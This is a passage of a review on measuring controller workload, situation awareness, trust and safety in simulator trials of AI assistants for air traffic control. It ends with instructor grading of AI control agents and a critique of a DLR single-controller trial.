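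The evidence that NASA-TLX measures workload is weaker than its popularity suggests. According to the HRI Scale Database entry *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), the original paper reported a test of validity but no measure of reliability. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, cite a review that found 68 definitions of mental workload. In their own experiment, people rated a typical human-computer interaction task using NASA-TLX and a newer questionnaire. They found little evidence that the two scales agreed, or that either detected the differences that matter in such work. An operator who checks advice on a screen is doing something similar, though the experiment did not involve air traffic control. Matthews (2019) suggests that such disagreements may arise because the ratings describe how operators see themselves, which is only loosely linked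 to how their brains process the task.

### Situation awareness

Most researchers use a definition by Mica Endsley, who divides situation awareness into perception, comprehension and projection. A controller might see that an aircraft has started to climb, understand that it will pass through another aircraft's level, and predict how close the two will come.

In Endsley's test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation at a moment the controller cannot predict and hide the displays. The controller then answers questions about the traffic, such as which aircraft are climbing or which pair will conflict next. Researchers score the answers against the true situation and restart the run. Scores from a short test are noisy. For a controller who would get 70% of such questions right, the score on an 18-question test has a standard error of about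 11 percentage points.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), which synthesizes 14 systematic reviews covering 38 instruments, finds the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT and cautiously recommends it as current best practice. Much of that evidence comes from Endsley's own meta-analyses. SAGAT detected a difference in awareness between conditions in 85.5% of the 152 studies where researchers expected one, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended, with enough freezes and participants. These percentages probably overstate how well SAGAT detects differences, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find what the researchers expected. They also don't measure how often SAGAT shows a difference where none exists. Evidence on its reliability is sparse and mixed.

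In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the traffic keeps moving and the displays stay visible while a researcher questions the controller. The controller may wait for a convenient moment to take each question, and the researcher then times the answer. A controller with a good picture of the traffic should answer quickly, because they either know the answer or know where to look. In a 1998 experiment by Durso and colleagues, expert controllers answered faster than intermediates, and intermediates answered faster than novices, with wider gaps for questions about the future. The results also predicted an expert's ratings of the controllers' performance. In Endsley's meta-analysis, however, SPAM detected only 64% of expected differences. Its scores also correlate with workload, so a controller may answer slowly simply because they are busy.

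The evidence so far suggests that asking questions while the traffic is running, as in SPAM, is more disruptive than freezing the simulation to ask them, as in SAGAT. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that six of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, while none of the 11 studies that checked SAGAT found such harm. A likely explanation is that participants must answer SPAM's questions while handling the traffic. A freeze may still change situation awareness, however. A controller who has just answered a question about one aircraft's level will probably look at that aircraft when the run resumes, and the pause gives the controller a rest, as the rating pauses in MAHALO did.

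EUROCONTROL decided against SAGAT for its simulations. Jeannot, Kelly and Thompson (2003), in *The Development of Situation Awareness Measures in ATM Systems*, reviewed nine measures and judged SAGAT too intrusive and unsuitable for simulations that link several sectors. They proposed a replacement, SASHA, in two versions. In the live version, an expert watches a copy of the controller's screen from another room and asks at most one question about every five minutes. The expert might ask which of two conflicts shown by a tool is more critical, or which aircraft the controller needs to transfer next. The expert rates the answer, and rates the time it took as "too short", "OK" or "too long". Controllers had objected to using the exact time, because a slow answer does not always mean poor awareness.

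The expert invents these questions during the run, because a single change of level in an earlier sector can remove a conflict that the scenario's designers had planned. This keeps the questions relevant but weakens the comparison with a baseline, because the expert can see whether the tool is on and may unintentionally ask easier questions in one condition than in the other.

The second version is a questionnaire that controllers fill in after each run. Six of its ten questions are general, three are about the tool and one is an overall rating. The general questions cover whether controllers felt ahead of the traffic, were surprised by anything or forgot to transfer an aircraft. Controllers regarded surprise as an important sign of lost awareness, but one instructor suspected that they would deny being surprised.

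Jeannot and colleagues scored SASHA and the existing measures on eight criteria. SASHA's live version got 12.5 points out of 15 and its questionnaire 11, compared with 9 for SPAM and 6.5 for SAGAT. But the criteria were largely practical, such as cost, preparation and intrusion, and did not include whether a measure could detect a real difference in awareness. The team had consulted controllers and instructors about SASHA but had not been able to validate either version in a real-time simulation. EUROCONTROL revised the questionnaire in 2007.

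Self-ratings of awareness have a more basic problem, because people cannot report what they failed to notice. The best-known self-rating scale, SART, did not correlate significantly with SAGAT or SPAM in most of the studies *Measuring Situation Awareness* covers. It did correlate with workload and with people's confidence in their own awareness. The outcome of a run can also affect the ratings, so a controller who missed a conflict that resolved itself may still report good awareness. SASHA's questions are more specific, which may help, but the answers still depend on memory and self-knowledge.

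Even a well-measured gain in awareness may bring little gain in performance. Bakdash (2021) combined 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between awareness and performance, so one accounts for about 7% of the variation in the other. Individual results plausibly ranged from −0.15 to 0.60. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate positive association, but even a correlation of 0.4 would leave 84% of the variation unexplained. A trial that finds better awareness with a tool still has to measure performance separately.

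### Trust

EUROCONTROL designed another questionnaire, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), to measure controllers' trust in new tools. *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Goillau, Kelly and colleagues, 2003) describes it as a set of modules. Controllers rate their overall trust at the start and end of a session, and they rate seven components of trust: reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness. Another module covers how their trust is spread among the tool, other equipment, colleagues and pilots, and the last is for comments.

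The team tried early versions of the questionnaire on four controllers and then on 20, during simulations at EUROCONTROL's experimental centre in 2000. The larger group objected to the central idea that trust comes in degrees. They either trusted a tool or did not, so a trust level of 57% meant nothing to them. Their confidence in the tool did vary with the situation, and they based their answers on that. The smaller group couldn't tell "accuracy" from "reliability", which casts doubt on whether the seven components are separate.

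A count of failures may not predict controllers' trust. The controllers said they could accept a tool that missed complex conflicts, such as two merging aircraft, but a single missed head-on conflict would end their trust. Controllers who don't use a tool don't always distrust it. In the second simulation, some ignored the medium-term conflict detection because they doubted its reliability, and others because they saw no use for it.

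SATI's average scores were low in the second simulation, which had suffered technical problems the week before. This suggests that the questionnaire responds to real unreliability, but the evidence is weak because Goillau and colleagues had no comparable group working with a reliable system. They left the main test, comparing SATI scores with performance and tool use, to later work.

General trust scales are easier to compare across industries. Lee and Moray used a single rating of overall trust. Madsen and Gregor used five components with five items each, and report good validity and reliability for their scale. Jian, Bisantz and Drury asked people how far they agreed with statements about a system, and treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. Goillau and colleagues preferred Madsen and Gregor's approach because they thought the emotional wording of alternatives such as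 Jian's could make people more negative. Much of the research behind these scales comes from simulated industrial plants, where operators can watch a process for longer than a controller can watch a conflict.

### Eyes, heart and brain

Researchers can take physiological measures without questioning the operator. The measures also run continuously, so researchers can match a change in the signal to a particular event, but it is difficult to work out what the change means.

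An eye tracker records where a person looks, for how long, and how their pupils change in size. Gaze direction is good evidence of what the operator looked at, and it can show that a controller accepted advice without looking at the aircraft involved, but not whether someone who looked also understood. Pupils widen with mental effort, but they also respond to light, which makes pupil size especially hard to interpret for tower controllers, who look out of a window.

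Studies that compare eye tracking with other measures of awareness have had mixed results. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes ten that used SAGAT or a variant, and four of them found a significant correlation with at least one eye measure. That criterion is easy to meet, because a study that tested ten unrelated eye measures at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of finding a significant correlation by luck.

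Heart sensors record the time between beats. These intervals usually vary less under mental effort or stress, so researchers take low variability as a sign of high workload. But talking also changes the variability because it changes breathing, and controllers talk for much of their working day. Skin sensors measure sweating, which rises with arousal of any kind.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and researchers use it to infer workload, fatigue or vigilance. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull to measure blood oxygen near the brain's surface. Oxygen levels at the front of the brain tend to rise with mental workload. Three studies in the reviews found that EEG measures correlated with scores on situation awareness probes. This is promising, but three studies are very little evidence.

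SafeTeam's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), a guide from a European research project on digital assistants in aviation, cautions that a rise in arousal could mean stress, engagement or surprise, and so recommends combining physiological signals with behaviour and the operator's own account. For example, it is reasonable to conclude that a controller's workload is high if their heart rate variability falls just as their ISA ratings rise and their replies to pilots slow down, but not from the fall in heart rate variability alone.

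### Adapting the scales to AI assistants

Researchers developed most of these instruments for tools with fixed rules. According to EUROCONTROL's *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, most existing methods for assuring human performance were not designed for AI that works as part of a team. To address this, the article sets out 165 design requirements and applies them to three prototypes.

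SafeTeam instead offers a set of measures that people who are not human-factors specialists can choose from. They cover workload, trust, the operator's sense of control, satisfaction with the tool's explanations, and how smoothly the operator and tool work together. SafeTeam also adds "automation awareness", which is how well the operator understands what the assistant is doing. After each run, operators rate six statements on a five-point scale, and researchers average the answers.

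This measure addresses a gap, since a controller may understand the traffic perfectly and still not know why a tool has stopped giving advice. But it is another self-rating, so an operator who confidently misunderstands the tool could score highly. Researchers also have to reword the statements for each assistant, so evidence that one version works does not automatically apply to the next. A stronger test would use SAGAT's method and ask factual questions about the tool, such as which aircraft it is currently ignoring.

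Other researchers want to measure situation awareness without stopping the task. In *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether brain signals are a valid measure of awareness while people performed a complex task and monitored automation. They collected EEG from 29 people and fNIRS from 24. A valid signal would be especially useful in live trials, where researchers can't pause the traffic. Harris, Mansikka and Virtanen adapt SAGAT, NASA-TLX and physiological measures for pilots, and point out that pilots work as part of a team. An AI tool may lower one crew member's workload by raising the other's, so a trial should measure both.

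### What the results mean for safety

The best reason to measure workload, situation awareness and trust is that they can reveal problems before anyone makes an error. Operators often cope with a poor tool by trying harder, so two tools may produce the same separation between aircraft while one leaves the controller with much less spare capacity for an emergency. A small trial with eight controllers would probably not produce a single loss of separation, but it can detect a moderately large change in workload ratings. If the differences between assisted and unassisted NASA-TLX scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the trial has 80% power to detect an average change of about 12 points.

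Perceived workload can also affect behaviour directly. Hart and Staveland note that operators who feel overloaded may drop tasks or rush, even when the demands are objectively low. If controllers report that a tool overloads them, its developers have a problem whether or not the ratings match any physiological signal.

High workload is a warning sign, and low workload can be one too. Workload may fall because the tool has removed unnecessary work or because the controller has stopped checking its advice, and the NASA-TLX score could be the same in both cases. Very low workload also makes it harder to stay attentive. SafeTeam describes a simulator study in which Casner and Schooler asked pilots at set moments during an approach what they were thinking about. With more automation, the pilots' minds wandered more when they had nothing to do, although they could have used the time to plan ahead.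 Once a tool is in service, managers may use the spare capacity to give each controller more traffic. Workload would then return to its old level, but the controller would depend on the tool.

Researchers can separate these explanations by checking how well participants still do the work the tool was not supposed to replace. In a trial of a conflict tool, researchers could ask controllers SAGAT questions about aircraft the tool has not flagged. If workload falls and the answers stay as accurate as before, the tool has probably removed unnecessary work. If the answers get worse, the controllers have probably stopped scanning part of the traffic.

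Higher trust in a tool can do more harm than good. Muir and Moray found that the more reliable an automated system was, and the more people trusted it, the less often they looked at it. This can be sensible, since a perfect system would not need watching. Suppose, though, that a tool is right 90% of the time, and a more persuasive display raises acceptance from 80% to 95% for good and bad advice alike. For every 100 pieces of advice, controllers will accept 13.5 more good ones and 1.5 more bad ones. This helps only if accepting a bad piece of advice does less than nine times as much harm as rejecting a good one. Rejecting good advice may waste a few seconds or a little fuel, while accepting bad advice can put two aircraft too close together.

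If the tool were right 99% of the time, the break-even ratio would rise from nine to 99, so the same increase in trust could be an improvement. The questionnaire would give the same result in either case, so researchers have to compare trust with how often the advice was right. They should preferably do this for each kind of situation, because the controllers who tested SATI said their confidence in a tool depended on the situation.

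## Measuring separation, response and quality of control

A simulator logs the position of every aircraft and the time of every clearance. Researchers can use this log to measure what operators did, without relying on the operators' ratings of their own workload or awareness. Most of these measures yield plenty of data, but counts of losses of separation yield very little.

| Measure | What researchers record | Data from a typical trial |
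|---|---|---|
| Loss of separation | Two aircraft come closer than the required minimum | Often none |
| Closest point of approach | The smallest distance between two aircraft as they pass | One value per encounter |
| Time to detect or resolve a conflict | When the controller first reacts to it, and when they issue the clearance that solves it | One value per conflict |
| Number of clearances | Instructions to change level, heading, speed or route | Often dozens per run |
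| Delay and fuel | Extra time and fuel compared with an undisturbed flight | One value per flight |
| Flight-path deviation (pilots) | Distance from the intended height, speed or track | Continuous |
| Decision time (pilots) | Time from an event to the crew's choice | One value per event, so perhaps one or two per flight |

### Separation

Losses of separation are rare in service. Werfelman (2013) describes an Australian Transport Safety Bureau study of 531 losses between January 2008 and June 2012, about one every three days nationwide. A trial in which eight controllers each work four half-hour runs, with 15 aircraft in the sector at a time, covers 240 flight hours. On a chart of European loss rates for 2010 to 2014 by the EU aviation safety agency EASA, the scale ends at 200 losses per million flight hours. Even at that rate, only about one such trial in 20 would contain a loss. Researchers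 can get more losses by adding traffic, but operators may use the tool differently when they are overloaded.

A simple count also treats very different events as equal. The Swiss regulator FOCA gives the example of a private jet that takes off behind a slower airliner on the same route and briefly gets too close, until the controller corrects its path. An FAA record from June 2023 describes a much worse event at Phoenix, where a controller mixed up two call signs and cleared the wrong aircraft for an approach. The airliner that should have received the clearance flew through the final approach path and came within 0.83 miles and 200 feet of another aircraft. The required separation was 3 miles or 1,000 feet.

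One remedy is to grade each loss by how much of the required separation remained. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study that did this for 1,293 controller errors in the US. The Phoenix aircraft kept 28% of the horizontal minimum and 20% of the vertical one. Many air traffic providers use broader severity grades that also account for closing speed and which safety barriers failed. But Kallinen, Barry and McFadyen (2023), in *Collision risk quantification for pairs of recorded aircraft trajectories*, point out that this grading is slow and subjective. It also can't be used to assess a trial in which no losses occurred.

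The closest point of approach is available for every pair of aircraft, whether or not they lose separation. If **r** is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and **v** is its relative velocity, and both fly straight on, they are closest after a time

t = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**),

and the distance between them is then |**r** + **v**t|. Suppose two aircraft at the same level cross at right angles, each flying at 480 knots. When the first reaches the crossing point, the second is still 6 nautical miles short of it. That looks like enough room, but about 22 seconds later they are only 4.2 miles apart, which is a loss of separation. To stay 5 miles apart, they would need a gap of about 7.1 miles at the crossing point.

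By measuring how far apart aircraft pass, researchers can detect a difference even if nobody loses separation. For example, the average might be 6 miles with a tool and 7 without it. They have to treat height separately, because an aircraft can safely pass directly above another if it is 1,000 feet higher. A smaller distance isn't necessarily worse, since a precise tool may let controllers drop a margin they no longer need.

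Kallinen and colleagues add that the closest approach describes only one point in the two flights. One controller might solve a conflict ten minutes ahead with a small turn and another might order a sharp turn at the last moment, yet both pairs of aircraft could pass 5.5 miles apart.

CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), from the trade association of air traffic providers, recommends adding a measure called time to conflict. An algorithm projects two aircraft's flight paths as if nobody will intervene, and calculates how soon they will be closest and how close they will get. This identifies encounters that complied with the separation rules but left little time to act. It can flag thousands of encounters a day at a large provider, so a trial will probably contain enough of them to compare conditions. But the measure can raise false alarms. If the algorithm lacks data showing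 that a climbing aircraft is cleared only to a level 1,000 feet below another, it may flag a conflict the controller has already prevented.

### Response times

Researchers cannot observe the moment a controller detects a conflict, so they usually infer it from the first visible reaction, such as marking the two aircraft on the display or issuing a clearance. A controller may spot a conflict early and wait to see whether it resolves itself, so a late clearance doesn't always mean late detection.

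Researchers also have to time responses from the same point in both conditions. Timing from when advice appears works only in the advisory condition, because the baseline has no advice. Researchers can compare the conditions more fairly by measuring how much time is left before the predicted loss of separation when the controller issues the clearance that prevents it. They also need a rule for conflicts that never develop because the controller moved one of the aircraft earlier for another reason, since leaving these out may exclude the best planning in the trial.

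An extra minute is worth far more close to a collision than well before one. Kallinen and colleagues model how long it takes a controller to notice a problem, get a message to the crew and have the aircraft safely out of the way. Noticing and starting to speak takes about 15 to 30 seconds, the message and reply usually take another 10 or so, and the manoeuvre itself takes 15 to 75. In their model, nobody can resolve a problem in under 45 seconds. After that, the chance that it remains unresolved after t seconds is

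exp(−(t − 45) / 45).

The controller has a 19% chance of being too late with two minutes' notice and a 5% chance with three. Going from nine minutes to ten makes almost no difference, because the chance is already tiny. The researchers chose this curve for its simplicity and long tail, so the percentages are rough. But they show why a trial should report how many conflicts controllers resolved in the last two or three minutes, as well as the average time. A tool could improve the average by helping controllers resolve easy, distant conflicts sooner, while making the few late resolutions even later.

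Averages hide slow responses in the cockpit too. Kallinen and colleagues cite a study in which pilots took a median of 9 seconds to respond to controllers, but the slowest took 40. For a longer decision, such as where to divert, researchers can time how quickly the crew commits to an airport, but they also have to judge the choice, because a crew that accepts the tool's first suggestion will be quick even if the runway is too short.

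Researchers often summarise flight-path deviation as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared deviation. Over three minutes, a pilot who is always 50 feet off the intended height scores 50 feet, and so does a pilot who flies perfectly except for five seconds at 300 feet off. The largest deviation, or the time spent outside a set tolerance, would distinguish the two.

### Clearances, delay and fuel

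Each clearance takes up radio time and gives the crew something to do, so fewer clearances are usually better. The number of clearances is especially useful for testing learned agents. According to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, agents trained by trial and error often make constant tiny changes to heading or speed, which would overload pilots. But a low number can also mean that the controller left aircraft at inefficient levels or neglected them.

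Delay and fuel are among the easiest measures to compare because researchers can calculate them for every flight. They should continue the calculation after the aircraft leaves the sector, because a controller can save fuel by handing a problem to the next sector. In *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace*, Pepper, Keane and colleagues (2026) therefore combine efficiency measures, including fuel and a UK score for inefficient flight paths, with a check on whether each aircraft met the conditions agreed with the next sector.

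### When a frequent event can stand in for an accident

To make a safety claim from these results, developers need a surrogate measure, a frequent event that stands in for the rare accident. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) write in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes* that a good surrogate should have the same or similar causes as the accident, and that the frequencies of the two should rise and fall together in different settings.

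The expected number of accidents is the number of surrogate events multiplied by the chance that each one becomes an accident. If a tool leaves that chance unchanged, halving the surrogate events also halves the expected number of accidents. Suppose, though, that a control centre has 100 losses of separation, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a collision. A new tool halves the losses, but controllers come to rely on it and react more slowly to the conflicts it misses. If each of the remaining 50 losses now has a 1 in 400 chance of ending in a collision, the expected number of collisions rises by 25%, from 0.1 to 0.125.

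Guo and colleagues tested their conditions on data from a study of 100 instrumented cars, which recorded 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes. Drivers with more near-crashes also had more crashes, and the researchers found no evidence that the two had different causes. Combining crashes and near-crashes gave more precise estimates of risk than using crashes alone, but consistently understated how dangerous a risk factor was. The ratio of crashes to near-crashes varied with road surface, road alignment and the amount of traffic.

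Drivers had braked, steered or otherwise reacted in 95% of the near-crashes but only 66% of the crashes. Guo and colleagues did not think this difference undermined near-crashes as a surrogate for crashes, because they did not count the driver's reaction as a risk factor. The difference is a more serious problem for an advisory tool, because a tool that encourages automation bias changes whether and how quickly the operator reacts, and that may determine whether an encounter ends in a near miss or an accident.

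The requirement is less strict if researchers only want to choose between designs. In guidance on simulating road junctions, the U.S. Department of Transportation argues that surrogates need to match real roads only in the relative differences between designs, or perhaps just their ranking, and not in the actual number of crashes or conflicts. By this standard, a trial could help a developer choose the safer of two displays without showing that either is safe enough for service. Someone would still have to check that the rankings from simulators agree with those from live traffic.

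That check is hard in air traffic control because accidents are so rare. *Are There Good Air Traffic Management Safety Indicators For Very Safe Systems?* (2006) favours counting incidents that controllers failed to resolve, in which the defences on the ground had been "used up". A trial could do this by recording every conflict that ended safely only because a pilot intervened, a collision warning went off or the aircraft happened to miss. Such a count is closer to the cause of a collision than a count of all losses of separation. But the article also raises the problem of how to test a claim to know the underlying accident rate, which a trial cannot solve.

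### Grading by instructors

Experts can assess whether a decision was risky even when nothing went wrong. Carvell and colleagues developed a detailed method for this, Machine Basic Training, which puts AI agents through an adapted version of the simulator exams that NATS gives its trainee controllers. The agents control the traffic themselves instead of advising a controller, so the method does not test an assistant, but it is useful here for measuring the quality of control.

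The original course lasts five months and covers requirements set by the UK regulator. Trainees practise on about 30 exercises in a fictional sector called Medway, and instructors grade them on six competencies. Over 15 workshops, controllers and instructors helped the researchers decide which parts to keep. They kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination, but fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance. They left out communication and human factors, which would matter a great deal for an assistant.

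Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as their developers like, but the exam exercises stay hidden. In the exam, an instructor watches three half-hour runs and writes a report on each, marking every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved. A separate assessor then reads all the reports and decides, without a fixed pass mark, whether each competency is satisfactory. The assessor may overlook a small, isolated error but not a repeated one, and an agent has to be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

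The exercises only work if the simulator reproduces the conflicts they were designed to create. To check this, Carvell and colleagues took clearances that trainees had issued on the college's simulator and replayed them in the simulator used for the agents. Instructors suggested that errors of up to 2.5 nautical miles horizontally and 500 feet vertically were unlikely to change which aircraft were in conflict. In the three exam exercises, 100%, 97.9% and 92.1% of aircraft stayed within those limits, and the researchers checked the others by hand.

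The limits are generous, since position errors of 2.5 miles in opposite directions for two aircraft could add or remove a full 5-mile separation. But the average horizontal error was about a quarter of a mile or less, so this should rarely matter. The check shows that the agents took much the same exam as the trainees, but not that the exam resembles live traffic.

### What the instructors found

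The assessor graded the optimiser Falcon once and the rule-based agent Hawk twice. The table shows whether each competency was satisfactory.

| Agent | Date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk | January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk | August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The written comments were more useful to the developers than the grades. In January, the assessor noted three cases of Hawk's aircraft missing their agreed exit levels and described its plans as short-term and not always fully developed. The developers changed Hawk to reach exit levels more efficiently and detect conflicts earlier. In August, every aircraft achieved its exit level and the assessor praised the forward planning. Falcon avoided this coordination problem because its developers had made the exit conditions a constraint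 on every plan.

Some of these results may be due as much to the test as to the agents. Richard Cannon, a NATS researcher interviewed in CANSO's *Exploring the potential of AI*, said the team had to limit how far ahead one agent could plan so it could run in real time for the instructor. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Hawk's improvement may also be partly specific to the exam. Carvell and colleagues describe only three exam exercises, so Hawk probably faced the same ones in August, after its developers had received detailed feedback on the first attempt.

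The safety grades are the most important result for anyone designing a trial. Both agents would have scored perfectly on a count of losses of separation, but the assessor failed them because they had not ensured separation. Suppose one aircraft needs to climb through another's level. A controller can clear it to 1,000 feet below the other aircraft, and the two will stay apart even if the radio then fails. If the controller clears it all the way up, expecting it to get through in time, separation depends on the climb rate, the wind and the pilot's reaction.

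Those predictions can be badly wrong. Pepper and colleagues compared predicted and actual descents of Boeing 737-800s over a week in July 2019. A standard model's predicted rate of descent was off by an average of 1,009 feet per minute. Their own model, fitted to local traffic, was off by an average of 566 feet per minute. An error of that size would put the predicted altitude off by 1,000 feet, the vertical separation minimum, in less than two minutes.

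A single run shows only one of the many ways the aircraft could have behaved. If an agent fails to ensure separation six times, and each failure has a 1% chance of causing a loss, the agent will still finish without a loss 94% of the time. An instructor can mark all six failures. *Reducing mid-air collision risk in controlled airspace* (Brooker, 2005) makes a similar distinction. It defines a hazardous situation as one whose outcome was not "system controlled", so a situation is still hazardous if two aircraft miss each other by luck.

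Researchers may be able to automate part of this judgement. The agent Mallard checks its plans by simulating different winds, slow pilots and a 15-minute loss of communication, during which every aircraft continues on its last clearance. Researchers could run the same check on every clearance that controllers issue in a trial, with and without an advisory tool, and count how many would lead to a loss of separation. That would give them hundreds of results even in a trial with no actual losses. They would first have to compare the results with instructors' marks, because experienced controllers may have good reasons to issue a clearance that fails the check if they intend to monitor and adjust it.

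### How far to trust the grades

Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors agree with each other. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 scenarios, which were replays of human trainees and agents lasting about half an hour. The average rank correlation between instructors (Spearman's rho) was 0.59, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64.

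The second figure adds little to the first, because W can be calculated from rho. With m raters and no tied ranks, W = (1 + (m − 1) × rho) / m, where rho is the average correlation. With seven raters, a rho of 0.59 gives a W of about 0.65, and even no agreement at all (a rho of 0) gives a W of about 0.14. When the researchers repeatedly shuffled the scores at random, agreement was much lower, so the instructors weren't guessing. But 0.59 is only moderate agreement, so a single instructor's grade is an unreliable basis for comparing two tools.

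Averaging several instructors' grades helps. If 0.59 is roughly the reliability of one instructor, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k instructors is

0.59k / (1 + 0.59(k − 1)).

This gives 0.81 for three instructors and 0.91 for seven. But grading takes a lot of time. Instructors in the rater study spent at least 66 hours just watching the runs. For a trial of eight controllers who each work four half-hour runs, three graders per run would spend 48 hours between them watching, before they wrote any reports. Researchers could save time by having experts grade only the busiest parts of each run, provided they choose those parts by a rule that ignores whether the tool was on.

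Adding more instructors would not remove a bias they all share. The instructors rated agents as consistently as they rated trainees, but they could still have been consistently too harsh on unfamiliar methods, which may have lowered Falcon's marks for its less conventional paths. Familiar technique is valuable because colleagues can predict it and notice when something goes wrong, but a tool might also find a better solution that no instructor would have taught.

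Graders can reduce this problem by marking separately whether a clearance was safe and whether it was conventional. In a trial of an advisory tool, they should also watch replays that hide the tool's display, so that they do not know which runs included it. An experienced instructor may still recognise the tool's style from the clearances alone.

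## What trials of controller tools have found

Recent European trials have tested tools for resolving conflicts between aircraft, sharing out flights, preventing overload and watching a remote airfield. Most of the tools are early prototypes. Two of the projects, CODA and ASTRA, aimed only for technology readiness level (TRL) 2, on a scale from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a system in routine service. The most detailed results come from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which tested whether one controller with support tools could run a sector that normally needs two.

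### One controller in place of two

DLR's idea of an AI partner for a single controller is a response to a shortage of controllers at nearly all European providers. *Increased Safety Goes Hand in Hand with Higher Cost Efficiency* (Hunger, Böhm and colleagues, 2025) describes a demonstrator with six tools, which DLR regards as a step towards that partner. One tool highlights aircraft that will be in conflict within five minutes. Another accepts requests from neighbouring sectors if they cause no conflict, and a third proposes conflict-free paths when the controller asks. The fourth shows when each aircraft must reach its exit level, the fifth forecasts where traffic will be dense, and the sixth uses sound to announce events such as sector entries.

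Seven controllers from Germany and Austria, with an average of 8.6 years' experience, took part in autumn 2023. Each handled a sector of upper airspace over north-west Germany, either alone with the tools or in a pair without them. Traffic was at 40% or 80% of the sector's declared capacity, the maximum number of aircraft it may take in a given period. Every controller worked in all four combinations of staffing and traffic, a 2 × 2 within-participants design. The researchers varied the order of the runs, changed the call signs so that controllers would not recognise repeated traffic, and analysed 47 minutes of each run.

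| | Pair, 40% traffic | Alone, 40% traffic | Pair, 80% traffic | Alone, 80% traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Losses of separation | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Exit-level errors per run | 4.3 | 5.8 | 10 | 9.3 |
| Share of time the controller spent talking on the radio | 14% | 2% | 22% | 2% |

Unlike most trials, this one produced several losses of separation, because the controllers did not know the sector and because the simulated pilots and neighbouring controllers deliberately did not correct mistakes. Its loss rates therefore can't be compared with those in live traffic, but the difference between the conditions is still interesting.

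Hunger and colleagues call the absence of losses in the single-controller runs "not significant but remarkable". The strength of this evidence depends on how many controllers had losses in the busy paired runs. If six different controllers each had one in those runs and none alone, a simple sign test would give p = 0.03. If one controller had two of the six, at most five controllers would show a difference, and p would be at least 0.06.

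More seriously, the two conditions differed in communications as well as staffing and tools. Pairs gave clearances by radio, while single controllers could send common clearances to any aircraft by datalink, a text link to the cockpit. The simulated pilots replied to datalink messages about as fast as they would by voice, whereas the usual datalink response time in service is two minutes. Hunger and colleagues first credit the conflict highlighting with preventing losses, but conclude that datalink was the main cause of the benefits. If so, a pair of controllers with datalink might have done just as well.

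The planted errors and the planners' coordination tool also favoured the single controller. In the paired runs, simulated pilots sometimes read back a clearance wrongly, and the controller had to hear the mistake. In the single-controller runs, the researchers replaced these errors with datalink failures, which were probably harder to miss because the system flagged them on the aircraft's label. The simulator gave planners only a limited electronic tool for coordinating with other sectors, so the second controller could contribute less than in a real control room.

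The workload results conflict. Controllers' ISA ratings during the runs averaged a relaxed 2.39 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the conditions. Controllers working alone answered the rating prompts faster than those in pairs, averaging 6.6 seconds compared with 8.3 (p = 0.011), which the researchers took as a sign of lower workload. But they acknowledge that paired controllers may have answered late because they were talking to each other. The p-value is also probably too low, because the test statistic fits an analysis that treated all 308 answers as independent, although they came from a handful of people. Questionnaires from the same trial showed slightly higher workload when controllers worked alone.

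Working alone may also have made coordination worse in light traffic. Aircraft left the sector more than 1,000 feet from the agreed level 4.6 times per run with one controller and 3.3 times with a pair. The difference was not statistically significant, but a plausible cause is that checking exit levels is the planner's main job and the highlighting tool did not cover them. The developers can fix that gap in the tool even without a significant result.

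Hunger and colleagues conclude that a single controller can handle 80% of declared capacity with a neutral or positive effect on safety, performance and the environment. For several measures, that conclusion relies on finding no significant difference, without a non-inferiority margin. A trial with seven people has 80% power only for effects of about 1.3 standard deviations or more, so it could easily miss a serious loss of awareness.

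The fuel results are hard to believe. In busy traffic, flights under a single controller burned 4,010 kg less fuel in total but flew only 21 nautical miles less. That is about 190 kg saved per nautical mile, while even a large long-haul jet burns only around 20 kg. In light traffic, they burned 3,225 kg more but flew only 2 nautical miles more. Distance can explain very little of either difference in fuel.

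The economic case also depends on the baseline. If a pair of controllers can handle 60 aircraft an hour, or 30 each, a single controller working at 80% of the pair's capacity handles 48, which is 60% more per person. Using similar reasoning, Hunger and colleagues estimate a potential 40% gain in cost efficiency. They describe this estimate as purely theoretical, and it excludes the cost of the tools. They also cite an earlier assumption that adding a second controller raises capacity by 60%. On that assumption, one controller without any tools could already handle 37.5 aircraft an hour, and the tools and datalink would raise that by only 28%. The trial could not test this because nobody worked alone without the tools.

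A related project, HYPERSOLVER, goes further by letting an AI system assign flights to controllers and reassign them as traffic changes. In this flight-centric approach, a controller follows particular aircraft through a large area instead of handling all the traffic in one sector. ENAC (2025), the French civil aviation university, held a four-day trial with controllers and supervisors in June 2025. It measured workload on the Bedford scale, awareness with SASHA and trust with SATI, and examined how much explanation users needed. ENAC's announcement gave no results. CORDIS lists safety risks and acceptance by controllers among the project's topics for further research, so the trial should not count as settling either.

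### Advice on solving conflicts

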